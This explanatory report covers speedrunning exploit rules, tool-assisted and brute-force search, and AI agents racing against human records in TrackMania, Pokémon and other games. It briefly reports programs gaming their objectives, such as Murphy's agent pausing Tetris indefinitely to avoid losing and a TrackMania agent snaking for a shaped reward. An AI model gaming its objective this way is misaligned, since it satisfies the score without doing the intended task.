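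The two approaches can still work together. Once an agent has walked through a wall with no collision mesh, the studio can add a script that pushes a character against that wall after every update, so the agent doesn't have to find the hole again. The script takes almost no compute, but it checks only that wall, so the studio would still need to run the agent from time to time to find the same fault elsewhere.

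## How do speedrunners decide which exploits are allowed?

Speedrunners decide by agreement, usually after someone has found the exploit. They ask whether they want it in their race, and they can allow it in one category and ban it in another, whereas a studio tester who sees a character jump over a locked gate has to ask whether the designers intended it.

### What a category specifies

A speedrun category sets when the clock starts and stops, what counts as finishing, which hardware and game versions players may use, and which techniques are banned. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Ocarina of Time* preserves an old set of rules for the 1998 adventure game *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*. The clock started when the player confirmed a choice on the file menu and stopped on the first frame of the cutscene after the final hit on the last boss, Ganon. Players using the Wii's download service could run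 only three unmodified versions of the game. The rules also banned savestates.

Timing rules can change a run's recorded time by minutes. *SwordlessLink's N64 The Legend of Zelda* (SwordlessLink, 2023) gives two times for the same tool-assisted run. TASVideos, a site that publishes such runs, counts from switching the console on to the last necessary input, which gives 2:03:41. Players on real consoles count from the hero's first movement to the start of Ganon's death scene, which gives 1:57:33. Hardware also affects times. According to The Gold Split's *Week #45*, *Super Mario Odyssey* runners gave the Switch 2 its own leaderboard because it loads the game faster. One of the first runs there beat the original Switch record.

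Most categories take their names from the goal and the permitted techniques. Any% means reaching the end by any route, and 100% means completing everything the community counts. Glitchless bans all glitches, at least in principle, while "no major glitches" bans only the most damaging ones. *All Skills No Major Glitches* sums up the last rule for *Hollow Knight* as "no floats, no Out of Bounds, no skipping important bosses". According to fireb0rn in *Any% No Major Glitches (NMG)*, the game's any% version of this category used to be called Glitchless. The newer rule is easier to enforce because it bans fewer glitches.

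Comparing two records shows how much time an exploit saves only if both runs have the same goal. The *Hollow Knight* record for 112% completion with all the optional boss sequences was 2:49:59 in 2025, according to GamesRadar+'s *Days before Silksong, speedrunner manages "perhaps one of, if not the grandest*. The record for just reaching the true ending was 1:00:59, according to GamesRadar+'s *Insanely hard Silksong true ending speedrun world record*. Most of that gap comes from the extra objectives. The 2019 version of *Link's Awakening* offers a fairer comparison, because players run 100% both with and without glitches. The glitchless run takes about 40 minutes longer, according to ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Getting Started*. In *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, a single exploit saves almost two hours.

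### Implicit and explicit rules

Speedrunners can't use a game's code to decide which exploits to allow, because the code permits every exploit that works. Scully-Blaker, in *A Practiced Practice* (2014), distinguishes a game's implicit rules, which players assume from its design, from its explicit rules, which the code enforces. Players of *Ocarina of Time* assume that they can't walk through a closed door. The explicit rules usually stop them, but a well-timed sideways hop in the Temple of Time pushes the hero, Link, slightly into the wall, and from there he can jump through the Door of Time and skip the first three dungeons. Scully-Blaker argues that speedrunners who do this aren't cheating with respect to the explicit rules, because "explicit rules cannot be broken".

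Players impose a third set of rules on themselves, the rules of a category. In a glitchless category, they agree to follow some of the implicit rules. For example, the code still allows a player to use a glitch to get Link through the Door of Time, but moderators will reject the run.

Ricksand, in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* (2021), objects that implicit rules depend on the expectations of an average player, whom nobody has defined. One dungeon in *Ocarina of Time* is full of solid-looking walls that players have to walk through, so even the assumption that walls are solid is doubtful. Explicit rules are no better as a standard for races, since speedrunners ban cheat codes even though they are part of the game's code. The distinction between implicit and explicit rules explains why speedruns look like cheating to some viewers, but moderators can't use it to decide which runs to accept.

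### A jump over a gate

The *Ocarina of Time* community had to rule on such a case when a player called Rosewater found the Gate Skip. According to Kotaku Australia, Link starts as a child on a high platform in Gerudo Fortress, which he normally visits only as an adult. A bomb blast throws him off the platform, and he slashes his sword in mid-air to carry himself over a large gate. The trick saves four to five minutes. Players thought only a tool-assisted run could do it until Daniel Baamonde, who held the Glitchless record, did it by hand.

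The old rules allowed both moves, under the names "damage boosting" and "jumpslashing in mid-air for more distance". But they banned some results, such as going out of bounds or crossing the desert beyond the fortress as a child. They didn't cover cases where permitted moves led to a result that players disliked. According to Makai, who held second place, Japanese players judged both techniques and results, while Western players judged only techniques.

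Players also disagreed about what "out of bounds" meant. Those who wanted a category about movement counted every place that the designers never meant Link to reach, however far he had got in the story. Those who liked big skips counted only "areas beyond the normal confines of the map". Standing on top of a boundary wall could be out of bounds under the first definition but not the second.

The community ended up with two categories. The first judges only techniques, and its rules state the principle as "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends." The second, Glitchless All Main Quests, is meant to feel more like a run without glitches, so it requires players to complete certain goals on the way. The rules of the first category changed in both directions:

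| Technique or result | Old rules | Rules in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage boosting | Allowed | Allowed |
| Going out of bounds | Banned | Allowed |
| Putting on hover boots to keep the speed of a blast | Banned | Allowed |
| Skipping the trials in Ganon's castle | Banned | Allowed if no glitch is needed |
| Opening underwater chests in iron boots | Allowed | Banned |
| Arbitrary code execution, or making the game run the player's own instructions | Not listed | Banned |

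The principle mattered far more than the gate. Baamonde's record fell from 3:35:29 in May 2017, under the old rules, to 2:12:14 by February 2023. Better play accounts for some of that, and starting the clock later accounts for up to three minutes. Tool-assisted runs by one player, SwordlessLink, make a cleaner comparison. SwordlessLink's run of *The Legend of Zelda* with all main quests took 3:26:38, 83 minutes longer than under the technique-only rules. The difference includes time spent on the required quests, but the all-main-quests category is meant to stop players from skipping them.

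### A jump to the last mission

The second dispute concerns *San Andreas*, which reads its missions from a long script of instructions. In 2019, players found that starting a side mission at a certain moment made the game jump to a different line of the script, which let them go almost straight to the end of the game. Rock Paper Shotgun's *New GTA* reports that any% times dropped from nearly four hours to 25 minutes. The trick, called AJS (arbitrary jump in script), worked only on the Windows Store version, according to Kotaku Australia.

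Any% had been the main category, and its name placed no limit on skips, so players who still wanted to race through the missions called their category "Any% No AJS". Moderators later moved the remastered versions to a separate leaderboard. According to a reply in the forum thread *San andras any% question*, on the main board "Any% No AJS is now Any%". The shorter name was clear as long as nobody could do AJS in the versions on that board.

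That assumption failed in January 2026, when players found a different route to the same kind of jump in the original PC version. GamesRadar+'s *After 21 years GTA San Andreas speedrunners discover a wild 31-step skip* lists some of the steps, which include winning $10,000 on horse races and drowning a motorbike in a lake eight times. A player called creezyful finished in 53:46. The record a few days earlier was 2:50:56, so the exploit saved 1 hour and 57 minutes. The any% record without AJS was 3:52:07 in March 2020, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest completion of Grand Theft Auto*, so the exploit saved about twice as much time as nearly six years of other improvements.

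The community split the leaderboard again so that the two kinds of run wouldn't compete. This meant it didn't have to decide whether the jump was a legitimate way to finish the game. Moderators of *Liberty City Stories*, another game in the series, had made the same choice in 2021. According to *[2021.02.28] Leaderboard changes* (2021), they created a new Any% category for a similar skip, renamed the old one "Any% (No AJS)" and kept the old one as the main category.

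### Why "glitchless" needs a list

If players agreed on a definition of "glitch", they wouldn't have to vote on each trick, but they disagree. In a TASVideos discussion with DrD2k9, CoolHandMike defines glitches as unintended behaviour and notes that other people use the word to mean coding errors. By CoolHandMike's definition, going out of bounds is always a glitch, even though the *Ocarina of Time* rules allow it.

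Ricksand prefers to separate a glitch, where the mechanic itself is unintended, from an exploit, where an intended mechanic has an unintended result. This use of "exploit" is narrower than is usual in game testing. Bombs are supposed to throw Link backwards, so using one to cross a gap is an exploit. So is letting Link die so that the game revives him closer to the next objective.

Ricksand then asks whether theories about the rules of sport could tell players which of these to allow. If a game consists of its formal rules, and those rules are the code, everything is allowed, including cheat codes. If the rules are whatever players agree on, any list of allowed exploits is as good as any other, and the same run might set a record one month and be invalid the next. Under a third theory, the rules depend on what the game is meant to test. This rules out walking through walls, but it also rules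 out dying on purpose to travel faster, since death is supposed to be a penalty.

Ricksand proposes allowing a mechanic if using it doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. Bomb jumps would be allowed because explosions push people in that world, but the Door of Time skip would be banned because nothing in the story lets Link pass through solid doors. Ricksand concedes that the test doesn't work for abstract games, that it would ban techniques many communities now allow, and that fans could defend a glitch as magic.

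Communities write lists of rules, then have to decide how to treat tricks that aren't on them. The old *Ocarina of Time* rules warned that anything questionable and unlisted was "probably banned". Saradoc's *Glitch-Restricted rules* goes further and bans newly found glitches before anyone has listed them. The *Majora's Mask* community instead tries to name every banned technique, according to *Eumeus14's N64 The Legend of Zelda* (Eumeus14, 2025). With a complete list of bans, players know what is allowed, but a new glitch is legal until the list changes. A catch-all ban prevents this, but players then have to ask a moderator about anything new.

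Some rules depend on how a player uses a trick. For the 2008 *Prince of Persia*, Smathlax's *Exploits considered major glitches in No Major Glitches runs* allows players to perform certain tricks, even deliberately, as long as they don't abuse them. Other rules exist only to protect another rule. Crash Team Ranking's *Glitchless Ruleset*, written for a racing game, bans the use of one particular rock because allowing it for small jumps would open a "legal loophole". The lists also need updating. The rules in the forum thread *Glitchless Ruleset Changelog + Discussion* have a version number, and a change takes effect only after three runners have used the same rules.

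### How developers respond

Developers can overrule speedrunners' decisions about exploits by changing the game. *The Speedrunning museum of accidents* (Scully-Blaker, 2018) sorts developers' responses into prevention, compromise and endorsement, with prevention the most common.

In the original *Wind Waker*, a glitch called super swimming let Link build up enough speed in the water to cross the sea in seconds. Before the 2013 remake was released, speedrunners at a public demonstration found that the glitch still worked and used it to crash the game. The finished version no longer had the glitch. Nintendo never explained why, so the demonstration may have had nothing to do with its removal. Nintendo also removed all known item-duplication glitches from *Tears of the Kingdom* in one update, as GamesRadar+'s *It took this speedrunner 139 hours to 100% Tears of the Kingdom* reports.

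Runners may still be able to use a glitch after a patch by playing an older version of the game, so they have to rule on versions as well as techniques. In *Glitchless Categories Added*, the *Tears of the Kingdom* moderators let players use any version and provide filters to separate the results.

The makers of *A Hat in Time* compromised by promising to fix any bug that players reported before release, but to leave an exploit alone after release if speedrunners valued it and it was unlikely to spoil the game for anyone else. They gave an early build to the speedrunner Narcissa Wright, who was likely to find ways to break the intended order of events. After release, a complicated series of button presses that put the player under the floor could stay, but they would fix a hole that people might fall into by accident. The rule depends on who is likely to encounter a bug, which a studio could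 estimate with testing agents that play like ordinary customers.

Developers rarely design a game for speedrunners from the start (endorsement), and such games have mostly failed to interest speedrunners. But speedrunners have influenced other games. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) cites several studios that say analysis of speedruns shaped their design decisions.

### Ruling after the discovery

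Even the technique-only rules for *Ocarina of Time*, which SwordlessLink calls "strictly logical", leave some cases to judgment. Their main principle applies only as far as "common sense allows", and players who aren't sure whether something counts as clipping through an object are told to contact a moderator.

Applying the rules can also require knowledge of the code, because watching the screen doesn't always show whether a trick breaks them. In the first version of the game, a player can damage the boss Bongo Bongo before the fight by dropping a bomb from the room above. Dropping a bomb is an ordinary move, but it damages the boss here because the boss appears so far below that the game never runs its update routine. The parts of it that can be hit therefore stay at a default position, where the bomb lands. The rules ban taking advantage of objects that haven't had a chance to update,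 so SwordlessLink fought the boss normally.

Communities that have studied one game for decades still have to revise their rules, so a studio is unlikely to write a complete specification before release. Speedrunners rarely try to write complete rules that early. When *Hollow Knight: Silksong* came out in 2025, Speedrun.com, the main leaderboard site, temporarily held back submissions so the community could set categories and rules. By then a player had already finished the game in 58:52, according to GamesRadar+'s *Hollow Knight Silksong speedrunner becomes the first person in the world*, so the community could consider real play when writing the rules.

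Speedrunners usually have a video of the trick and often an explanation of how it works, and they only have to decide whether to accept it. A tester's job is harder because a test oracle must first detect the behaviour among thousands of hours of ordinary play. An oracle that checked for banned techniques would have missed the Gate Skip, because every move in it was allowed, but one that checked for unexpected results, such as a child beyond the gate, could have caught it.

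Speedrunners can also settle disagreements more easily than a studio can. They can split a category and let both groups keep racing, but a studio has to decide whether the same gate should stop every player.

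## What do tool-assisted speedruns and brute-force search find?

Many glitches in tool-assisted speedruns require timing exact to a single frame, or a position exact to less than a pixel, so ordinary play would rarely reveal them. People have found many of these glitches by stepping through a game slowly and watching its memory. They mostly use search programs afterwards, to work out the exact inputs for a trick or make a known route a few frames faster, though the programs sometimes find new tricks too.

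### Making a run frame by frame

A person, a search program or a language model can edit a TAS's input file. The file works because the emulator behaves identically each time. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, points out that NES emulation is completely deterministic, so the same inputs from the same starting point always give the same result. Random events repeat too, because the game computes its random numbers. If the TAS's maker needs a guard to step left, they can change an earlier input until the guard does.

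Frame advance stops the emulator after each frame and waits for the next input. Loading a savestate and recording new inputs over the old ones counts as one re-record. A memory viewer shows values that the screen doesn't. In *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, one byte at a fixed address holds the number of lives. According to TASVideos, *Super Mario 64* players have built a memory viewer called STROOP just for that game.

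Tool-assisted speedruns can take a lot of trial and error. *Challenger's SNES Prince of Persia "warp glitch" in 07:15.383* (Challenger, 2026) lists 62,095 re-records for 26,166 frames, or about 143 for every second of play.

The run skips 15 levels in the first minute. When a player chooses to end the game from the pause menu, the game runs one more frame before it quits. If the player does this on the last frame before the prince enters another room, the game spends the extra frame loading that room while it is already partly shut down. Loose rubble then appears as a cloud of garbage graphics. If the prince touches the cloud during that one frame, the game writes a value to the wrong place in memory, which can change the current level. (Some other runs use memory corruption to make a game run the player's own code.)

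Players took years to make this glitch useful. In 2014, one posted a short tool-assisted speedrun of the Japanese version that used it. Another tried to replicate that run in 2018, but the third corruption failed. Players later found that the glitch could warp the prince from level 1 to level 8 in the American version. Challenger also had to let the prince die on level 17 while touching the exit, because otherwise level 20 would begin with a softlock.

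A trick that works in an emulator might not work on a real console, so some makers of tool-assisted speedruns play their input files back on a console. According to Ukikipedia, a *Super Mario 64* wiki, most makers use the emulator Mupen64-rr for this reason. Another emulator, BizHawk, reads the controller even on lag frames, when the game doesn't, so its files need converting before a console can play them.

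### Why a program can't try everything

A NES controller has eight buttons, each pressed or not pressed, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs per frame. Ten frames, a sixth of a second, allow

256¹⁰ = 2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

sequences. A program that tried a million sequences a second would need about 38 billion years.

Choosing the best input one frame at a time is fast enough but doesn't work. When Murphy tried it on *Super Mario Bros.*, Mario at best twitched in place, because a single input rarely affects a player's progress on the next frame.

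A better way is to leave out unnecessary inputs. The TASVideos thread *Brute-force script for short, well-defined goals* notes that even one button allows about a billion sequences over 30 frames. Most of these press and release the button repeatedly, with little effect. If the program presses the button at most once, for any length of time, only 466 sequences remain.

A program can also discard repeated states. The jump button has no effect for most of the time Mario is in the air. If it has no effect for ten frames, all 1,024 ways of pressing it lead to the same state, and the program needs to continue from only one of them. Murphy's program saved time on repeated states by storing up to 100,000 results. If it reached the same state and tried the same input again, it looked up the result instead of running the emulator.

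Faster programs help too, but not nearly enough to offset the growth in sequences. In *Programming a brute-force bot (that's useful for a TAS)*, written with Yrr, TASVideos founder Bisqwit estimates that an early bot checked around twenty positions a second. A later bot for the NES version of *Prince of Persia* averaged 350,000 states a second, according to TASVideos. That is 17,500 times as fast, but with 256 possible inputs per frame, the extra speed lets a search look less than two frames further ahead.

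### TrackMania: improving a few seconds at a time

Replay files in the racing game *TrackMania* hold only inputs (*Trackmania Nations/United are now internally TASable*), and the game is fully deterministic. But SaiMoen counts 131,073 possible steering values for each hundredth of a second in *Understanding Bruteforce Intuitively*. Trying every steering combination over four hundredths of a second, at 1,000 attempts a second, would take more than nine billion years.

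The usual brute-force tool for the game, TMInterface, therefore starts from a run a person has already driven. It changes some of the inputs at random, keeps the new version if it scores better, and repeats. Although it is called brute force, this is a local search, so it can get stuck on a run that no small change improves.

The person has to make several choices first:

- The base run has to be close to the trick they want, since the search improves whatever it starts with.
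- The window in which inputs may change rarely needs to be longer than six seconds. A change near the start of a long run alters everything after it, so it is very unlikely to help.
- The score might be the car's speed, its distance from a chosen point, or a mixture of the two. Players can also write their own scoring code, according to TMInterface's documentation.
- The program also needs to know when to measure the score.

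If a player wants the car to leave a sharp turn as fast as possible but measures speed throughout the turn, the program may just make the car faster on the way in, where its speed is highest. SaiMoen recommends measuring only the last 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. Players can also draw a box that the car has to be in for an attempt to count. But if the score is distance to the box, the car tends to turn until it faces the nearest side squarely, which can spoil the line the player wanted.

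A player couldn't get the program to find a noseboost, a trick in which the car gains a burst of speed from landing on its nose. Almost every random attempt misses a box placed far away, where the player wants the car to land, so SaiMoen suggested starting with a closer box and moving it away in steps, searching again each time. The search can then find inputs that a person would struggle to drive, but only because the player already knew about the trick and where it should lead.

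Some random changes also have no effect. SaiMoen writes in *Explaining Input Simplification* that different steering inputs can produce exactly the same run. If a program smooths the inputs first, almost any change leads to a different run, so it wastes fewer attempts.

### Super Mario 64: running the game without the emulator

An emulator spends time imitating graphics and sound hardware that a search doesn't need. Fans have reconstructed the source code of *Super Mario 64*, so a search program can run just the parts that move Mario. *Super Mario 64 bruteforcers*, by FramePerfection, is a set of such programs for improving existing runs. For each program, a person writes code that sets up the game's state, changes the inputs and scores the result. The code might start just before a jump and score Mario's speed twenty frames later. Wafel, another tool for the game, lets a script save the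 state, advance any number of frames and go back.

There is little published evidence about what these searches have found. In a TASVideos thread, Alyosha, Tompa and colleagues discuss a bot called Scattershot, and one player reports that it had just clearly beaten human TAS makers in the level Whomp's Fortress. The player links to a video but doesn't say how many frames the bot saved or what its makers had to specify. The next post reports a 47-frame saving on another route but doesn't credit the bot.

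People still find savings by hand. One run on TASVideos finishes the game with only one of Bowser's keys, and its notes credit individual players with savings of one or two frames each. One player saved a frame in each of two levels by starting with a slide kick.

### Prince of Persia: searching a whole route

The best-documented large search uses the 1990 DOS version of *Prince of Persia*. *eien86's DOS Prince of Persia in 13:08.53* (eien86, 2021) describes a bot called Jaffar, which runs on an open-source copy of the game. Jaffar uses breadth-first search, which looks at every state the game can reach after one frame, then every state after two, and so on. If the search leaves nothing out, the first sequence of inputs to reach the exit is the fastest possible.

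Level 1 takes 243 frames, about 20 seconds. Even with only six choices per frame, there would be about 10¹⁸⁹ possible input sequences, but eien86 counts about 16.6 billion re-records for the level. The search is so much smaller because the prince can't interrupt most of his moves, so on most frames the player's input makes no difference. eien86 reports that the bot proved the level 1 route optimal. The count for all the levels was 817,608,423,040 re-records, about 13 million times as many as in Challenger's run.

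Even on a supercomputer, the search was possible only because eien86 limited it to a route the community had worked out over decades. People found the biggest shortcuts using emulators and memory viewers. In the level 7 shortcut, a guard walks backwards through slicing blades, survives a two-storey fall because the prince leaves the room and comes back, and then helps the prince through a closed door. The bot then found the fastest way to perform this sequence.

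A route search can't rule out a better route, and eien86 later made a run ten seconds faster, according to TASVideos' *Prince of Persia*. The search also depends on the version of the game. On the Amiga, the guards' random behaviour differed enough that eien86 couldn't use the bot and had to redo the route by hand, TASVideos reports.

The bot helped add new tricks in other versions of the game. According to TASVideos, eien86 started the Game Gear run from a human player's route that already passed through gates and walls. eien86 credits a later version of the bot with helping to add new tricks and faster movement. On the NES, eien86 spent about five weeks mapping the game's memory, writing a script for each level, running the bot and rewriting the scripts as discoveries came in. The NES run includes precise inputs that end levels early. A search through billions of states along a route can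 evidently find a nearby glitch by chance.

### A program that learned its own objectives

In all these searches a person chose the score. Murphy wanted a program that could work out what counts as progress in any NES game. The paper appeared at a joke conference, but the program is real. It works like this:

1. Murphy plays the game briefly, and the program records all 2,048 bytes of the console's main memory at every frame.
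2. The program looks for bytes that tend to go up, on the assumption that winning means making some number larger.
3. It cuts Murphy's inputs into pieces of ten frames, such as holding right and jump, so that it doesn't have to try every combination of buttons.
4. It keeps 40 possible continuations, up to 800 frames long, and tries several next moves with each. It commits to the ten frames with the best prospects, then repeats.

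A single byte often isn't enough to track progress. In *Super Mario Bros.*, level 1-4 leads to level 2-1, so the second number falls from 4 to 1 as the player advances. The program therefore compares bytes in order, as a dictionary compares letters. The pair (2, 1) ranks above (1, 4) because 2 is greater than 1, and the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. The program builds many such orderings and gives more weight to those that rise most between the start and end of the recording.

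The program took about an hour to produce 16 seconds of play. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it finished level 1-1 every time and usually died in 1-3. It also exploited a bug. Mario bounced off one enemy and up towards the feet of another, which should have killed him. But the game treats any contact while Mario is moving downwards as a stomp, even if the enemy is above him. Mario had just started to fall, so he killed the enemy and got an extra bounce, which took him to a platform he couldn't otherwise have reached. The program used this bug without being given any information about it, though Murphy had to recognise it as a bug.

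In *Bubble Bobble*, when the dinosaur was in trouble, Murphy's program paused the game for about a thousand frames, until it happened to find a good way to continue. In *Tetris*, placing a piece earns a few points, so the program stacked the pieces badly, then paused just before losing and never resumed. The pause in *Tetris* exposed a weakness in Murphy's objective rather than a bug in the game, because the objective gave the program no reason to keep playing.

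Murphy's own code also had a bug. For a long time, Mario would jump onto a ledge to collect four coins and stay there until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends trying to improve the search before noticing, while writing the paper, that the program was weighting its objectives incorrectly. After Murphy fixed this, Mario took the coins and went on.

### What the hardness result does and doesn't say

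*Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard* (Aloupis, Demaine and colleagues, 2012) proves that deciding whether Mario can reach the end of a level is NP-hard if levels can be of any size. A method that solved every such level efficiently would also efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a level. Take the formula

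(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z)

For each variable, Mario chooses between a path for true and a path for false, and he can't go back to take the other. Each path lets him unlock the brackets that his choice satisfies. If he makes x true, he can unlock the first bracket but not the second. At the end, he has to walk through every bracket, so he can finish only if his choices make the whole formula true. Three variables give eight combinations, but 100 give about 10³⁰, and no known method avoids this kind of growth for every formula.

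The result describes how the work grows as levels get larger, so it doesn't show that any particular level is hard. A level on a cartridge has a fixed size and a finite number of states. A program could in principle search them all, and eien86's bot apparently searched enough of them to settle the first level of *Prince of Persia*. Aloupis and colleagues also show that the work grows much more slowly if the screen stays the same size. In *Super Mario Bros.*, nearly everything far enough off the screen returns to its starting state, so the game stores little about the rest of the level. The theorem doesn't explain why searching one real level can still be impractical.

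The theorem also doesn't cover major glitches, because Aloupis and colleagues assume that the game follows the rules its developers intended. If Mario could slip through the wall between two paths, he might finish the level without solving the puzzle. The proof is also about whether he can finish, whereas a speedrunner wants to know how fast he can do it.

*You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels* (2024) goes further and shows that generalised versions of some later Mario games are undecidable, which means that no program can correctly determine for every level whether it can be completed. This can't be true of a game on a real console, because the console's memory is finite.

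### From tool-assisted runs to human ones

A player normally ends a level of *Super Mario Bros.* by grabbing a flagpole and waiting for the flag to come down. If Mario grabs the pole while he is inside the block at its base, the game skips the wait. Motherboard reports that people discovered this flagpole glitch while improving the game's tool-assisted speedrun, and that speedrunners gave up on it because it seemed too hard or even impossible for a person to perform.

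The glitch was difficult partly because it needs Mario's position to have particular fractions of a pixel, which the game stores but doesn't show on the screen. Running straight to the flagpole in level 1-1 gives the wrong fractions. In late 2016, a player called Sockfolder used an emulator to work out a series of movements that a person could perform to get the right fractions. Speedrunners were soon using the glitch in levels 1-1, 4-1 and 8-3.

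It doesn't save time everywhere, because the game moves on to the next level only once every 21 frames, or about 0.35 seconds. A player who finishes ten frames sooner saves either nothing or a full 21 frames, depending on whether ten frames is enough to reach an earlier transition point. Saving 21 frames on each of the three levels adds up to about a second.

Experts then underestimated how fast people could finish the game. Around 2018, the former record holder Darbian estimated that the best possible human time was between 4:55.5 and 4:55.6. Darbian also estimated a player's chance of success at each hard trick on a good day: about 30% for the flagpole glitch, 10% for a wall clip in 1-2, 85% for level 8-1, and 40% each for 4-2 and 8-2. If the 30% applies to each of the three flagpoles separately, a player would succeed at all of these in about one attempt in 2,700, not counting the difficult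 last level.

In August 2026, Walker reported in *Super Mario Bros. Speedrunners Are 0.1 Seconds Away From Perfection* that the human record was six frames from perfect, and Niftski's run of 4:54.299 that October cut the gap to two frames. A gap that small can only come from the last level, 8-4, because time lost in earlier levels comes in steps of 21 frames. まみむめRTA (2026) likewise says in *人類限界へあと0.03秒！『スーパーマリオブラザーズ』RTAでNiftski氏がマリオになりきり世界記録を更新* that 8-4 is the only level where time can still be saved.

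Other techniques have also become feasible for human players. The level skips in *Prince of Persia* at first needed frame-perfect inputs and lucky random numbers, but players have since worked out easier versions. In *Super Mario 64*, a player called Marbler finished the game on a real console without pressing the jump button. The run took 86 hours, according to GamesRadar+'s *For the first time in 28 years, Super Mario 64 has been*. It relied partly on techniques that only TAS makers had used before, according to Set Side B's *How Super Mario 64 Was Beaten Without The A Button*.

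The gap between tool-assisted and human times sometimes stays large. *Beating Illusion of Gaia in 17 Minutes* describes a TAS that corrupts the adventure game's save data to duplicate 50 jewels in the first town and warp to the last boss. By the timing that human players use, the run took 16:27, while the human record at the time of writing was 1:18:09. A studio may have reason to fix a glitch like this even if it seems too hard for ordinary players. Speedrunners thought the flagpole glitch was too hard for humans until one of them found an easier way to set it up.

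## How close do learning agents come to speedrun records?

Learning agents have beaten human records in the racing game *TrackMania*, after practising one track at a time along a route that people supplied. Language models are further behind, and in a 2026 test on nine games, none reached a human record under the normal limits. In both cases, the agents gained time mostly by following a known kind of route better, and there is little sign that they found new exploits.

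### Racing against TrackMania records

The first hobby projects were much slower than people. Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I*, a history of *TrackMania* agents up to early 2024, describes one called TMRL that received only the distance to the edge of the road in 19 directions and took 44.4 seconds on a test track. Laurens Neinders, a student, cut the time to 38.4 seconds by giving an agent the shape of the road ahead, so that it could plan beyond the next bend. An average player took 37.0 seconds and the best player 34.3.

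Linesight, an open-source project for *TrackMania Nations Forever*, came much closer to the records. Its agent receives the screen as a greyscale image of 160 by 120 pixels, and its reward is the distance the car covers along a reference line over the next seven seconds. The developers first tried it on Hockolicious, a famous one-minute track, running the game at nine times normal speed. After 80 hours, or about a month of non-stop play at normal speed, the agent finished in 54.06 seconds. That time, which human players had taken six years to reach, would have tied for 20th place among runs without shortcuts.

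Linesight has since beaten ten of twelve world records in the game's official campaign. Its developers classify all its runs as tool-assisted and tell users not to submit them to the official leaderboards.

Another hobbyist, Yosh, trained an agent on A01, the first track in the game. The human record of 23.79 seconds had stood for two years. According to Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania’s untouchable record*, the agent came within hundredths of a second of the record after 400 hours of training and eventually beat it.

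These agents are specialists. The PedroAI project tried to train one agent to drive any track, and after 169 days the agent could finish all 100 tracks it had practised on. But its average time on almost every track was too slow for even a bronze medal, and it had stopped improving.

Hobbyists have also tried this with games that have fewer tools for training agents. Schwarz's *A Competitive Time Trial AI for Need for Speed Most Wanted* describes an agent for a 2005 racing game in which Schwarz had once set an unofficial world record. Before training, Schwarz had to hack the game to read its state, build a real-time training environment, and steer the car through a virtual controller. *TrackMania* players, by contrast, already had TMInterface, which can speed up the game and save its state.

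### Who supplies the route and the tricks

A Linesight user first has to drive the track or find a replay of someone else driving it. Linesight's *Custom training* says that the program turns the replay into a reference line with a point every 50 centimetres. The line doesn't have to be fast. The version of *Custom training* in a modified copy of the project says that the developers usually drive along the middle of the track. The agent therefore gets its route from the line but has to find its own speed, braking points and path through each bend.

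The seven-second limit also affects what the agent can learn. Suppose a car loses ten metres in the seven seconds after an unusual manoeuvre but gains thirty metres later. The agent will learn to avoid the manoeuvre, because the reward includes only the loss. For the same reason, it could treat a shortcut as worthless if the shortcut keeps the car away from the reference line for more than seven seconds.

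Some agents also needed help to learn tricks that players already knew. One such trick, the neo-slide, keeps up a car's momentum around a sharp corner. The driver steers fully, stops steering for a split second, then steers again while braking. A bad neo-slide is slower than none, so an agent that tries one by chance usually learns not to repeat it. Yosh solved this by rewarding the agent for every neo-slide, whether or not it helped. The Autopian's *How a YouTuber Spent Years Teaching AI How to Beat Him* describes the agent snaking down the straights to collect this reward. Yosh then removed the reward, and the agent gradually dropped the slides that didn't save time.

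The A01 record raises a similar problem. It relies on two speedslides, which gain time only at high speed, and the car is barely fast enough on A01. Hall of Dreams expected that an agent trained only on this track would struggle to discover them, and suggested starting on faster tracks, where they are easier. The experiment in *Engineered rewards (speedslide, neoslide)* instead gives a Linesight agent a small reward for each of the two techniques on A01.

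A skilled agent can still miss a better route. Yosh called one of his agents unbeatable because he couldn't beat it on any of its three training tracks. The tracks had no checkpoints between start and finish, and other players quickly found shortcuts on all three. With a shortcut, a player could save time without driving nearly as well as the agent. Without shortcuts, the professional commentator Wirtual needed more than ten hours on the simplest track to beat the agent's 29.00 seconds with a 28.98.

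### Language models playing live

Language models can start with some knowledge of a game from their training data, so they don't need a month of practice to know where to go. The PokéAgent Challenge (2025) included a speedrunning track for *Pokémon Emerald*. Entrants could submit runs from July to November 2025, and the organisers provided a basic agent and a connection to an emulator. As in ordinary play, an agent saw the current frame and chose the next action or a short series of actions.

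SpeedrunBench, which Fujinuma and colleagues published in October 2026, includes a similar test on *Pokémon Blue*, where the goal is to earn the first gym badge. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or just over 11 minutes. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. Kimi K3 got stuck early in the game. The three models that finished would have scored the same on a test that counted only completion, although the slowest took about three times as long as the fastest.

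Even the best of these runs contained large mistakes. Claude Opus 5 blacked out twice, meaning all its Pokémon had fainted, and had to recover each time.

### Editing a run

SpeedrunBench also has two settings in which the agent works more like the maker of a tool-assisted speedrun. The agent writes a complete list of inputs, one for each frame, and a program replays it from a fixed starting state. The program then returns how many frames the run took to reach the goal, or how far it got if it failed. The agent normally gets 200 turns, with one replay per turn, and sees no images. It starts with a working run in one setting and has to build one from scratch in the other.

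The nine games are *Super Mario Bros.*, *Super Mario Land*, *Mario Kart 64*, *Pokémon Blue/Red*, *Civilization I*, a browser maze called *Astray*, and the open-source games *SuperTux*, *SuperTuxKart* and *Tuxemon*. The last three resemble the Mario and Pokémon titles but are less likely to appear often in a model's training data. Most tasks cover only part of a game, such as one level or the first gym.

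No agent matched a human record on any game under the normal limits. Averaged across the games, the best agent took more than twice as long as the record holders. The agents did best on short platform levels. *SuperTux* gives the clearest comparison, because several models played the same level under different conditions. The starting run took 9,498 frames, and the human record is equivalent to about 1,730:

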